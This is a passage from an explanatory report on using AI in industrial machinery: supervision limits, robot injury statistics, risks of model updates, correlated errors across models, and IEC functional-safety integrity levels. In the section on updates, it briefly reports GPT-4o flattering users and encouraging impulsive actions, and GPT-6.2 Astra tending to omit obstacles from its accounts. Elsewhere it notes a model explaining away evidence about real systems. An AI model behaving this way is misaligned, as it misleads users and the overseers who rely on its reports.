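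*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments mostly measured average performance, but a plant may keep a supervisor to catch a rare error that could kill somebody. A supervisor who makes routine decisions slightly worse could still be worth having, but only if they catch that error, which complacency makes less likely.

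Taking over can fail even when people are paying attention. For several minutes the Lion Air captain kept the aircraft under control by repeatedly trimming its nose up. He then handed control to the first officer without telling him that this was necessary. The first officer trimmed too little and pulled on the column with a force of up to 46 kilograms while the aircraft descended. KNKT found that the captain's silence contributed to the first officer's difficulty. The same thing could happen at a control room shift change if the outgoing supervisor has been correcting a model's recommendations all afternoon without recording the corrections.

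Sometimes a supervisor has too little time to intervene. A robot arm moving at 1.5 metres per second reaches a technician one metre away in two-thirds of a second, so even an alert supervisor with a stop button would probably be too late. Human supervision is more plausible for a tank that takes ten minutes to overheat, provided the supervisor has an independent thermometer and the authority to stop the process.

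After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed cameras that alert the driver and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that these measures began to address the problem. They should help keep drivers attentive, but tracking a driver's eyes doesn't show whether the driver understands what is on the screen.

### Injuries around industrial robots

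*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers file with OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. A scanner that reliably detects a standing person may miss a hand, and the paper recommends guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs.

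Deaths are rarer. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) counted 41 in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the victim. Many of these strikes happened during maintenance.

Maintenance staff often have to work inside the safety fence, where it doesn't protect them. A robot that looks switched off may be waiting for a signal, which a technician may trigger by freeing a jammed box. A plant that assessed its palletiser only during normal production would miss the hours when people are closest to the arm. These risks support McDermid and colleagues' suggestion that factories should have a way to disable a robot's autonomy before maintenance begins.

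Minor injuries are much more common than they appear from either set of figures. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) found 1,076 claims in that state alone. Of these, 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. About a fifth came from overexertion and similar strains, which a collision sensor would not prevent. Three-quarters of the claims involved collaborative robot arms, which share a workspace with people. That share is surprisingly high, since such robots were not yet widely available when the period began, and it may partly reflect how the researchers classified the claims.

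None of these studies gives the risk per robot or per hour of work near one. The studies of deaths and of Ohio claims relied on keyword searches, which would have missed any record that called a robot only "the machine". The published summaries also do not separate robots with learned models from those that repeat a fixed program. Most robots in the older records probably ran fixed programs, so the figures are a baseline for the danger of moving machinery rather than an estimate of what AI adds.

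### What carries over to learned models

Ariane 501 showed that a good record in one setting doesn't establish safety in another, and the same is true of learned models. Their limits are, if anything, harder to find. An engineer could have calculated when Ariane's inertial unit would fail, because it failed when one number became too large, but no single number determines when a palletiser's model stops recognising shiny film.

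The limits of human attention also apply to AI systems, since they depend more on the person than on the machine. Language models may worsen the problem by giving reasons for their advice. An old control screen showed a wrong valve position only as a number, but a model can add a fluent explanation, which a busy supervisor may take as a sign that somebody has checked the value. Maintenance staff can learn the path of a robot that repeats the same program, but they lose that protection if a model chooses a new path for every box.

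HSE's percentages do not apply to trained models. They come from systems for which engineers could, in principle, write down the correct behaviour in full, and Negri points out that nobody can do this for a trained model. Mistakes that HSE would have counted under specification might now arise in the choice of training images, so a modern count could produce quite different percentages.

A general model might handle faulty sensor readings better than older automation. MCAS acted on whatever its sensor reported. Shortly after the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft took off, its left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. A model with access to both readings might detect that both could not be correct and alert the crew. But it might also explain the difference away, as Anthropic's models did with evidence that they had reached real computer systems. Engineers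 can write a simple rule that compares the two sensors every time.

Repairing a trained model also differs from repairing conventional software. After the Ariane accident, investigators reproduced the failure in simulation and identified the conversion that had caused it. Engineers could protect that conversion without changing the rest of the program. If a palletiser's model mistakes a crouching technician for a sack, the developer can retrain it with more pictures of people crouching, but retraining changes parameters throughout the model. The new version may recognise the technician but start dropping sacks that the old one handled well.

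## Updates and failures shared by many sites

When engineers commission the palletiser at the flour mill, they check that it can lift sagging sacks and that the scanner stops the arm when somebody steps into the cell. A retrained model can make the results of those checks out of date even though nobody at the mill has touched the robot. If the vendor sends the new version to all 2,000 plants, they may all acquire the same fault at once.

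### What changes after commissioning

Many AI products rely on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and exchanges data with the plant over the internet. The developer can change the model without visiting the plant, and will eventually retire it because keeping old versions running ties up expensive hardware. A palletiser may stay in service for fifteen years, but developers seldom keep a hosted model available for nearly that long, so the palletiser's owner should expect to have to replace the model several times.

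Vendors and integrators also edit the model's instructions. Suppose technicians complain that a maintenance assistant is long-winded, and the vendor adds the line "Answer in no more than five steps". The assistant starts merging or dropping steps, and for one pump it leaves out isolating the power. The vendor may not have thought of such a small edit as a safety change.

The plant changes too. HSE traced a fifth of the control-system failures it studied to changes after commissioning, and some changes are so gradual that nobody treats them as modifications. Suppose the palletiser's model makes 1 error per million cartons and 20 per million film-wrapped packs. If film makes up 5% of the plant's output, the average is about 2 errors per million items. If customers come to prefer film and its share grows to 50%, the average rises to 10.5, even though the model, camera and robot are the same.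 Engineers call this drift, meaning that the conditions of use have moved away from the test conditions. New lamps or a replacement camera with slightly different colours can cause drift overnight.

### Updates that passed their tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

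The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began fully restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

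A change that makes a chatbot flatter people could also matter in a maintenance assistant. A technician who writes "The pressure has probably gone by now, hasn't it?" needs a model that won't simply agree. The plant would also have had no warning that it needed to test for this.

A software update also caused failures at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's cars had long included a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicted what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had the new release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the updated software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

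The first known case occurred on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The old feature had been harmless until the prediction software changed, so testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem. OpenAI's separate tests of its changes had the same weakness.

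Incidents continued after the correction. Waymo believed that its cars now behaved better around school buses than human drivers did, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is investigating further cases there from January 2026. In one of the 19 violations the district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

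In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after it. That count alone doesn't show that the correction failed, because the period after the correction was much longer than the two months before it, the fleet was growing, and some of the later incidents may have had other causes. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026.

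An update can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in tests than GPT-6 Astra, but it has a greater tendency to leave out obstacles. That tendency might be a good reason for a plant that checks inspection records to stay with GPT-6 Astra.

### Worse answers from an unchanged model

A hosted model can get worse even if the developer doesn't update it. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about poor answers. The complaints at first looked like normal variation, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic found three faults in the systems that ran the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put odd characters or broken code into the output. The third, an error in translating the software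 for one type of chip, made the system choose poorer responses more often.

One fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's summary of the InfoQ article. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the faults internally.

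The date of the routing repair depended on where a customer obtained the model. According to FAUN.dev, the repair was made on 4 September on Anthropic's own service, 16 September on Google's cloud and 18 September on Amazon's. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. A plant that used the model through Amazon could therefore have waited two weeks longer for the repair than one that used Anthropic's own service.

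A plant could look for such faults by sending the model the same 20 test questions every morning. If a fault spoils 16% of answers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 will be wrong. If it spoils only 1%, the chance falls to 18% each morning, and staff may dismiss a single wrong answer as chance. A developer or vendor that sees thousands of requests an hour can notice a small change much more easily, provided it is measuring the right thing.

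### Keeping an old version or taking the new one

Many developers let customers choose a dated version of a model. An integrator can fix the system to that version so that it doesn't change when the developer releases another, which keeps the tests from commissioning relevant for longer. This would protect a plant from an update like OpenAI's, but not from faults like Anthropic's, because the computers running a model can go wrong while its version stays the same. For more control, the plant can run a copy of the model on its own machines, but it is then responsible for maintaining them.

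However, a plant that stays on one version of a model also keeps that version's faults. If the developer discovers that the model mistakes crouching people for sacks and corrects this in the next version, a plant still using the old one is left with a known danger. Updating may also be harder later, because a plant that skips four versions and moves to the fifth when the developer retires the old model has to deal with all the differences at once, possibly by a deadline it did not choose.

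Whether a plant benefits from updating depends heavily on how well it can test new versions. Suppose 19 out of 20 new versions halve the plant's rate of uncaught errors, and the other multiplies it by ten. A plant that installs a version without testing it can expect 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.975 times its old error rate, so it gains almost nothing. If its tests catch four out of five bad versions and it keeps its old version in those cases, the expected rate falls to about 0.62 times the old one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a firm that updates an office chatbot every week might sensibly wait before updating a robot.

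For most machinery, staying on one version and testing each replacement on the finished system before installing it seems the better policy. This works only if somebody at the plant reads the developer's notices about faults and can act on them quickly. When a fault is too dangerous to leave until a correction has been tested, the plant can restrict what the system does. For example, it could stop the palletiser from handling film, or take it out of service while people are working nearby.

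### The beta-factor model

Updates also affect how failures spread across sites. If 2,000 plants each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the expected total is 20. This average is the same whether the failures are unrelated or all have one cause, but the risk of a very bad year is much higher if they have one cause.

If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, is

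√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.5

Most years would then have between 11 and 29 failures, and even 40 would be extremely rare. A vendor could plan for that by keeping enough technicians and spare parts.

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Reliability engineers often allow for it with the beta-factor model, normally for small groups of duplicate equipment, such as two pumps that back each other up. The model assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures affect all the units together, and the remaining 1 − β affect that unit alone.

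With β = 0.1, the 1% yearly chance of failure at each plant splits into a 0.9% chance of a separate failure and a 0.1% chance of a failure that hits every plant. The separate failures average 18 a year. The shared failure adds an average of 2, because it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting all 2,000 plants. The average total is still 20, but the standard deviation is now about 63, nearly all of it due to the shared failure.

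The value 0.1 is only illustrative. The assumption that a shared failure reaches every site is extreme, since a fault in handling film, for example, would not affect plants that stack only cartons. The last row of the table shows the case where a shared failure is ten times as likely but affects only a tenth of the sites.

| Assumption | Average failures a year | Shared failure | Standard deviation |
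|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 20 | None | 4.5 |
| β = 0.1, every site hit | 20 | 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000 failures | 63 |
| β = 0.1, a tenth of sites hit | 20 | 1 in 100 chance of 200 failures | 20 |

A plant's operator has little reason to care about β, since the plant's own risk is 1% in every row. Shared failures matter more to the vendor, the insurer and anyone who depends on many of the plants at once. If the 2,000 sites were waterworks, a country could manage 20 failures scattered over a year, but losing all 2,000 on one morning would be a national emergency.

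A good record is weak evidence about β. The plants have a 98% chance of going 20 years without the shared failure, and in that case they would average 18 failures instead of 20. Their record would slightly understate the true risk, and it would look exactly like that of a fleet with no shared failures and a 0.9% chance of failure at each site.

Sites with the same defect don't always fail at the same time. If a model can't cope with glare, each plant has trouble when the sun shines into its camera, which may happen on different days. For many sites to fail together, they also need a shared trigger, such as a simultaneous update or an outage at the company hosting the model.

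Vendors can therefore reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages. Suppose the palletiser's vendor sends a new version to 20 plants a week before the other 1,980 get it. At 5,000 items a day each, the 20 plants make 700,000 picks in that week. If the update has raised the error rate from one in a million to one in 100,000, the vendor should see about seven errors instead of the usual one or none, and can stop the release. If the rate has only doubled, a week is far too short to detect the change. The 20 plants need to include some with film, sagging sacks and low sun, or the trial will miss faults that appear only in those conditions.

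### Whether a second model makes an independent check

A plant might run a second model from a different developer and stop the robot whenever the two disagree, but even a small overlap in the models' errors removes most of the expected protection. Suppose each model errs once in 1,000 picks and the robot makes 5,000 picks a day. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong about once in a million picks, or once every 200 days. If a tenth of each model's errors are shared, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 picks, or once every two days.

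Studies have found that language models make the same errors far more often than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

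Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since models that all gave the right answer would then count as making the same error. That would also help explain why the more accurate models agreed more. But similar results have appeared in work that doesn't use multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas errors by different human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters shrinks the typical error by only 8% if their errors correlate at 0.77, compared with 42% if their errors are independent.

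A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but it was often outvoted because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the 15 included weaker models and nobody knows for certain beforehand which model will be best.

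Results for computer programs are more encouraging. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed an entry test and then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

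Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while groups of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups didn't fail at all. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A plant that asks three agents to write a conveyor program may therefore gain more from clarifying what "safe to restart" means than from adding a fourth agent.

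Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting is achieved in practice. They tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Combining five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or rewording the request, so asking the same model twice is a particularly weak check.

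None of these experiments tested models that control machines or analyze images of pallets, and most of the models are older than those now on sale. A plant can measure how much two models' errors overlap on its own task by running both on the same 10,000 recorded images. If the first model gets 100 images wrong and the second gets 40 of those wrong too, comparing their outputs would expose 60 of the first model's errors, plus any of the other 40 where the two models made different mistakes. Catching 60% of errors is useful, but it is far below the 99.9% that the plant might expect from a second model that errs once in 1,000 picks.

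### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo's fleet is the best-documented case of many machines sharing the same driving software. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance.

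An outside study also found a large benefit, though over fewer miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded US research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash exposes fewer people to injury. The injury figures could therefore make the cars' driving seem safer than it is.

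Waymo's own figures suggest that the shared driver performs fairly consistently across cities. Its rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, although differences in how cities record crashes may explain part of that. Most of the variation in Waymo's percentage advantage over human drivers therefore comes from the human rate.

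These comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars showed a shared weakness in 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put more weight on avoiding other hazards. The seven cars had the same defect and met similar conditions on the same day. A common-cause failure can affect part of a fleet in this way without affecting the rest.

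Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. But its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not appear in its injury record even if that record covered freeways.

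| Fault | Cars recalled | Immediate restriction | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on from stopped school buses | 3,067 | None in the recall report | 5 to 17 November 2025; NHTSA is examining later incidents |
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026, the day of the incident | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 19 May 2026, the day after seven cars did so | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
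| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway trips stopped in November 2026 | Not ready by 30 November 2026 |

Waymo also recalled the fleet in November over how its cars responded to police directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the correction on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

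The restrictions took effect much faster than the software corrections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that one empty car drove into deep water on a 40 mph road, and that Waymo barred the whole fleet the same day from places and weather with a high risk of similar flooding. If a human had been driving, only that driver might have learned from the mistake. A software correction can also reach every car, but the freeway incidents recurred, which shows that installing a correction across the fleet doesn't establish that it works everywhere.

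Waymo can act this quickly because it develops the driving system, builds it into the cars and owns all of them, so it knows which software each car is running and has no outside owners to notify. The palletiser's vendor has 2,000 customers, some of whom have locked their software to an old version or disconnected the robot from the internet. If the vendor finds that its model misjudges film-wrapped packs, it may have to call the plants to ask which ones stack them.

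## Safety functions that do not depend on the model

The faulty model keeps moving robot arms while the vendor calls plants about film-wrapped packs. Until a correction arrives, the people nearby depend on equipment that can stop an arm regardless of the model's commands. Engineers used such equipment to protect people from unreliable controllers long before AI. They needed to know roughly how often a controller failed, but not why.

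The general standard for such equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protective equipment working correctly. A related standard, IEC 61511, covers process plants such as refineries.

### From a hazard to a target

Engineers first list the hazards and estimate how often each would hurt somebody if nothing intervened. They then decide what rate they can tolerate and look for ways to reduce the estimated rate to that level. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, gives the usual order of preference: make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the users. For the palletiser, that could mean a weaker arm, then a fence and a scanner, then a warning sign.

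A safety function belongs to the middle step. It is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. In the palletising cell, a laser scanner detects people near the arm, and a safety controller cuts the power if the arm moves towards them.

Suppose the model sends a dangerous command 0.1 times a year (once in ten years) and a person is within reach 20% of the time. Without protection, the arm would hit somebody 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. The plant decides that it can tolerate 0.0001 times a year. Engineers call each occasion on which the safety function has to act a demand, and Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for how often the function may fail to act:

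tolerable rate ÷ demand rate = 0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005

The scanner, the safety controller and the switches that cut the power may therefore fail, between them, on at most one demand in 200.

A supervisor with a stop button would not meet this target. HSE assumes that a person fails to act correctly on about one demand in ten, or at best one in a hundred where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. At one in ten, the arm would hit somebody 0.002 times a year, which is 20 times the tolerable rate.

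### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how reliable they must be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. It limits the probability of failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or continuously. The table combines figures from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) and the instrument maker PR electronics.

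| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 to 10 |

The palletising cell's limit of 0.005 falls in the SIL 2 band, but a function that only just qualifies for SIL 2 could fail twice as often as this cell allows.

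The calculation also assumes that dangerous commands are no more likely when somebody is within reach. A model that misclassifies a crouching technician as a sack violates this assumption, because the error can occur only when a technician is there. If all dangerous commands were like this, the 20% would no longer apply and the limit would fall to 0.001, the strictest end of the SIL 2 range.

### Why a better model earns little credit

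If the next version of the model sent dangerous commands only 0.01 times a year, demands on the safety function would fall to 0.002 a year. The function would be allowed to fail on 5% of those demands, so SIL 1 would be enough. The plant could then buy simpler protective equipment and test it less often.

In process plants, IEC 61511 rules out most of this benefit, because it does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about 0.088 times a year (IEC, 2003). The standard doesn't apply to a palletiser, but under the same rule engineers would have to assume that the better model fails dangerously 0.088 times a year instead of 0.01. The safety function could then fail on at most 0.0057 of demands, which is hardly easier to achieve than 0.005 and still requires SIL 2.

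The limit of 0.00001 an hour is also the top of the SIL 1 band for functions in continuous use. A plant that claims a lower rate for its control system is in effect calling it a safety system, so IEC expects the plant to have designed it as one. When an ordinary control system serves as protection against other failures, IEC lets the plant claim a risk reduction of less than a factor of ten, partly because the same system may have caused the problem it is supposed to correct.

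Engineers dislike this limit, and Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls the sentence that sets it probably the most argued-over in IEC 61511. The palletiser's vendor could object that it has better evidence than most makers of control systems. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a dangerous command would show that the rate of such commands is below 0.00001 an hour, and 2,000 robots accumulate those hours in about a week. But that rate would be an average across all the robots, and the rate at a plant with glare could be far higher. The vendor would also have to record every dangerous command, including those sent when nobody was nearby. The limit therefore seems sensible for trained models, even though it treats good and mediocre ones alike.

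If the plant kept its original safety function, the better model would still reduce the expected rate of injuries from 0.0001 to 0.00001 a year.

A cautious integrator could also assume nothing about the model. In that case, the arm might be about to hit somebody at any moment, so almost any dangerous failure of the safety function could lead to an injury. The function could have at most 0.0001 dangerous failures a year, or about 11 per billion hours.

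| Assumption about the model | Dangerous commands a year | Limit for the safety function | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.1 | 0.005 failures per demand | SIL 2 |
| Ten times better, with full credit | 0.01 | 0.05 failures per demand | SIL 1 |
| Ten times better, with the IEC 61511 limit | 0.088 | 0.0057 failures per demand | SIL 2 |
| None | Any number | 11 dangerous failures per billion hours | SIL 3 |

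In this example, making the requirement completely independent of the model's error rate raises it by one safety integrity level, but the plant would not have to recalculate it each time the vendor released a new version.

### Worn parts and wrong designs

A safety function can fail because a part breaks or because somebody designed it wrongly. Engineers call the first a random hardware failure. They can't predict when a particular relay will stick, but they can estimate the failure rate for thousands of similar relays and test each one regularly. For a simple device, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the time between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year, the probability is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044, which is low enough for the palletising cell. If the plant tests only every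 two years, the probability doubles to 0.0088, which is still within SIL 2 but too high for this cell.

A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as an error in the design or the instructions, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Replacing the part doesn't help, and an identical backup fails too, as it did on Ariane 501. Since nobody can look up the failure rate of a design error, standards instead require engineers to write down what the function must do, trace each requirement to a piece of the design, review and test the design, and control changes. The IEC concedes that engineers can often assess systematic causes only qualitatively.

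Learned behaviour doesn't fit either approach well. When a trained detector misses a crouching technician, nothing has worn out, so the failure is systematic, but the developer can't trace it to a line of code or a mistaken requirement. ISO/IEC lists the lack of a prior specification among the main obstacles to verifying AI, along with limited test coverage and drift. It also warns that if a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

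The detector's errors are not independent, even though they look random in a test report. A technician in pale overalls against pale sacks looks much the same in three images running, so a detector that misses the technician in the first image will probably miss them in the others. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of images. If its errors were independent, the chance of missing the same person in three images running would be one in a million. The formula for worn relays assumes this independence, so it would make the detector seem much safer than it is.

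### AI inside and outside the safety function

TR 5469 covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. A plant can put AI inside a safety function, for example by using a trained detector instead of a laser scanner to decide when to stop the arm. It can keep the AI outside and protect people with conventional safety functions, as the palletising cell does. Or engineers can use AI as a tool to design a safety function that contains no AI.

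In the classification suggested by ISO/IEC (2024), these become six usage levels. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the palletiser |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A trained detector stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model looks for early signs that the scanner is failing |
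| B1 | Helps develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A model drafts the program that stops the arm |
| B2 | Helps develop a function that cannot | A model drafts the scanner's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The model that directs the arm |
| D | Outside, and separated well enough to have no effect | A model that writes the shift report |

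The model that directs the arm belongs at level C because its errors determine how often the safety function has to act. ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes this demand rate. The scanner works without the model, but the calculation used to justify SIL 2 included an assumption about the model. An integrator who assumes nothing about the model and installs a SIL 3 function instead could argue for level D.

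The classification also sorts AI technology by how well engineers can check it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I but leave gaps for Class II that extra methods can fill. In 2024, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III at any usage level except D. Different parts of one product can belong to different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A large general-purpose model seems a strong candidate for Class III.

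ISO/IEC describes several designs that limit what such a model can do. A monitor can switch to a simpler conventional controller when it detects something unsafe, or several models can vote. A "safety cage" is a conventional function that passes on only commands within a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the cage ends up controlling the machine and the plant loses the benefit of the AI.

A cage also has to allow for the distance an arm travels before it stops. If an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second and the equipment takes 0.4 seconds to detect a problem and stop the arm, it can travel up to 0.6 metres past the limit. The integrator has to set the limit at least that far from the nearest place a person could be.

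None of these designs helps much if the protection shares a weakness with the model. Suppose an integrator connects the safety monitor to the model's camera, and one dangerous command in 20 results from glare that also blinds the monitor. The monitor would then fail on at least 5% of demands, however reliable its electronics are, so it could not do better than SIL 1. *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control* (Brazier, 2025) describes how one faulty level switch at the Buncefield fuel depot in England disabled both an alarm and the automatic shutdown. IEC requires engineers to check for such common causes of failure, both between protective systems and between them and the ordinary controls.

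### Standards for vehicles and the next drafts

The car industry has gone further than most in writing rules for AI within safety functions. Its main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Another, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't detect a pedestrian in fog. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both to AI. It adds a way of tracing AI errors to their causes, methods for turning vehicle safety requirements into requirements for a model and its training data, and rules for monitoring the system after sale.

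ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that its own AI is safe enough in its own vehicle. It does not set detailed product requirements for all AI systems, which ISO considered impossible because uses differ so much and the technology is changing so fast. This approach gives engineers room to deal with the actual setting, but a weak argument is harder to spot than a missed numerical limit. In October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* as a new project, the start of a series of full standards.

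For other industries, the successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440. TR 5469 only offers guidance, but Part 1 of the new series will set requirements for the same three uses of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

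The next edition of IEC 61508 will depend on this series. Its draft scope, published by the British standards body BSI, includes Class I AI, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It has no such provision for Class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

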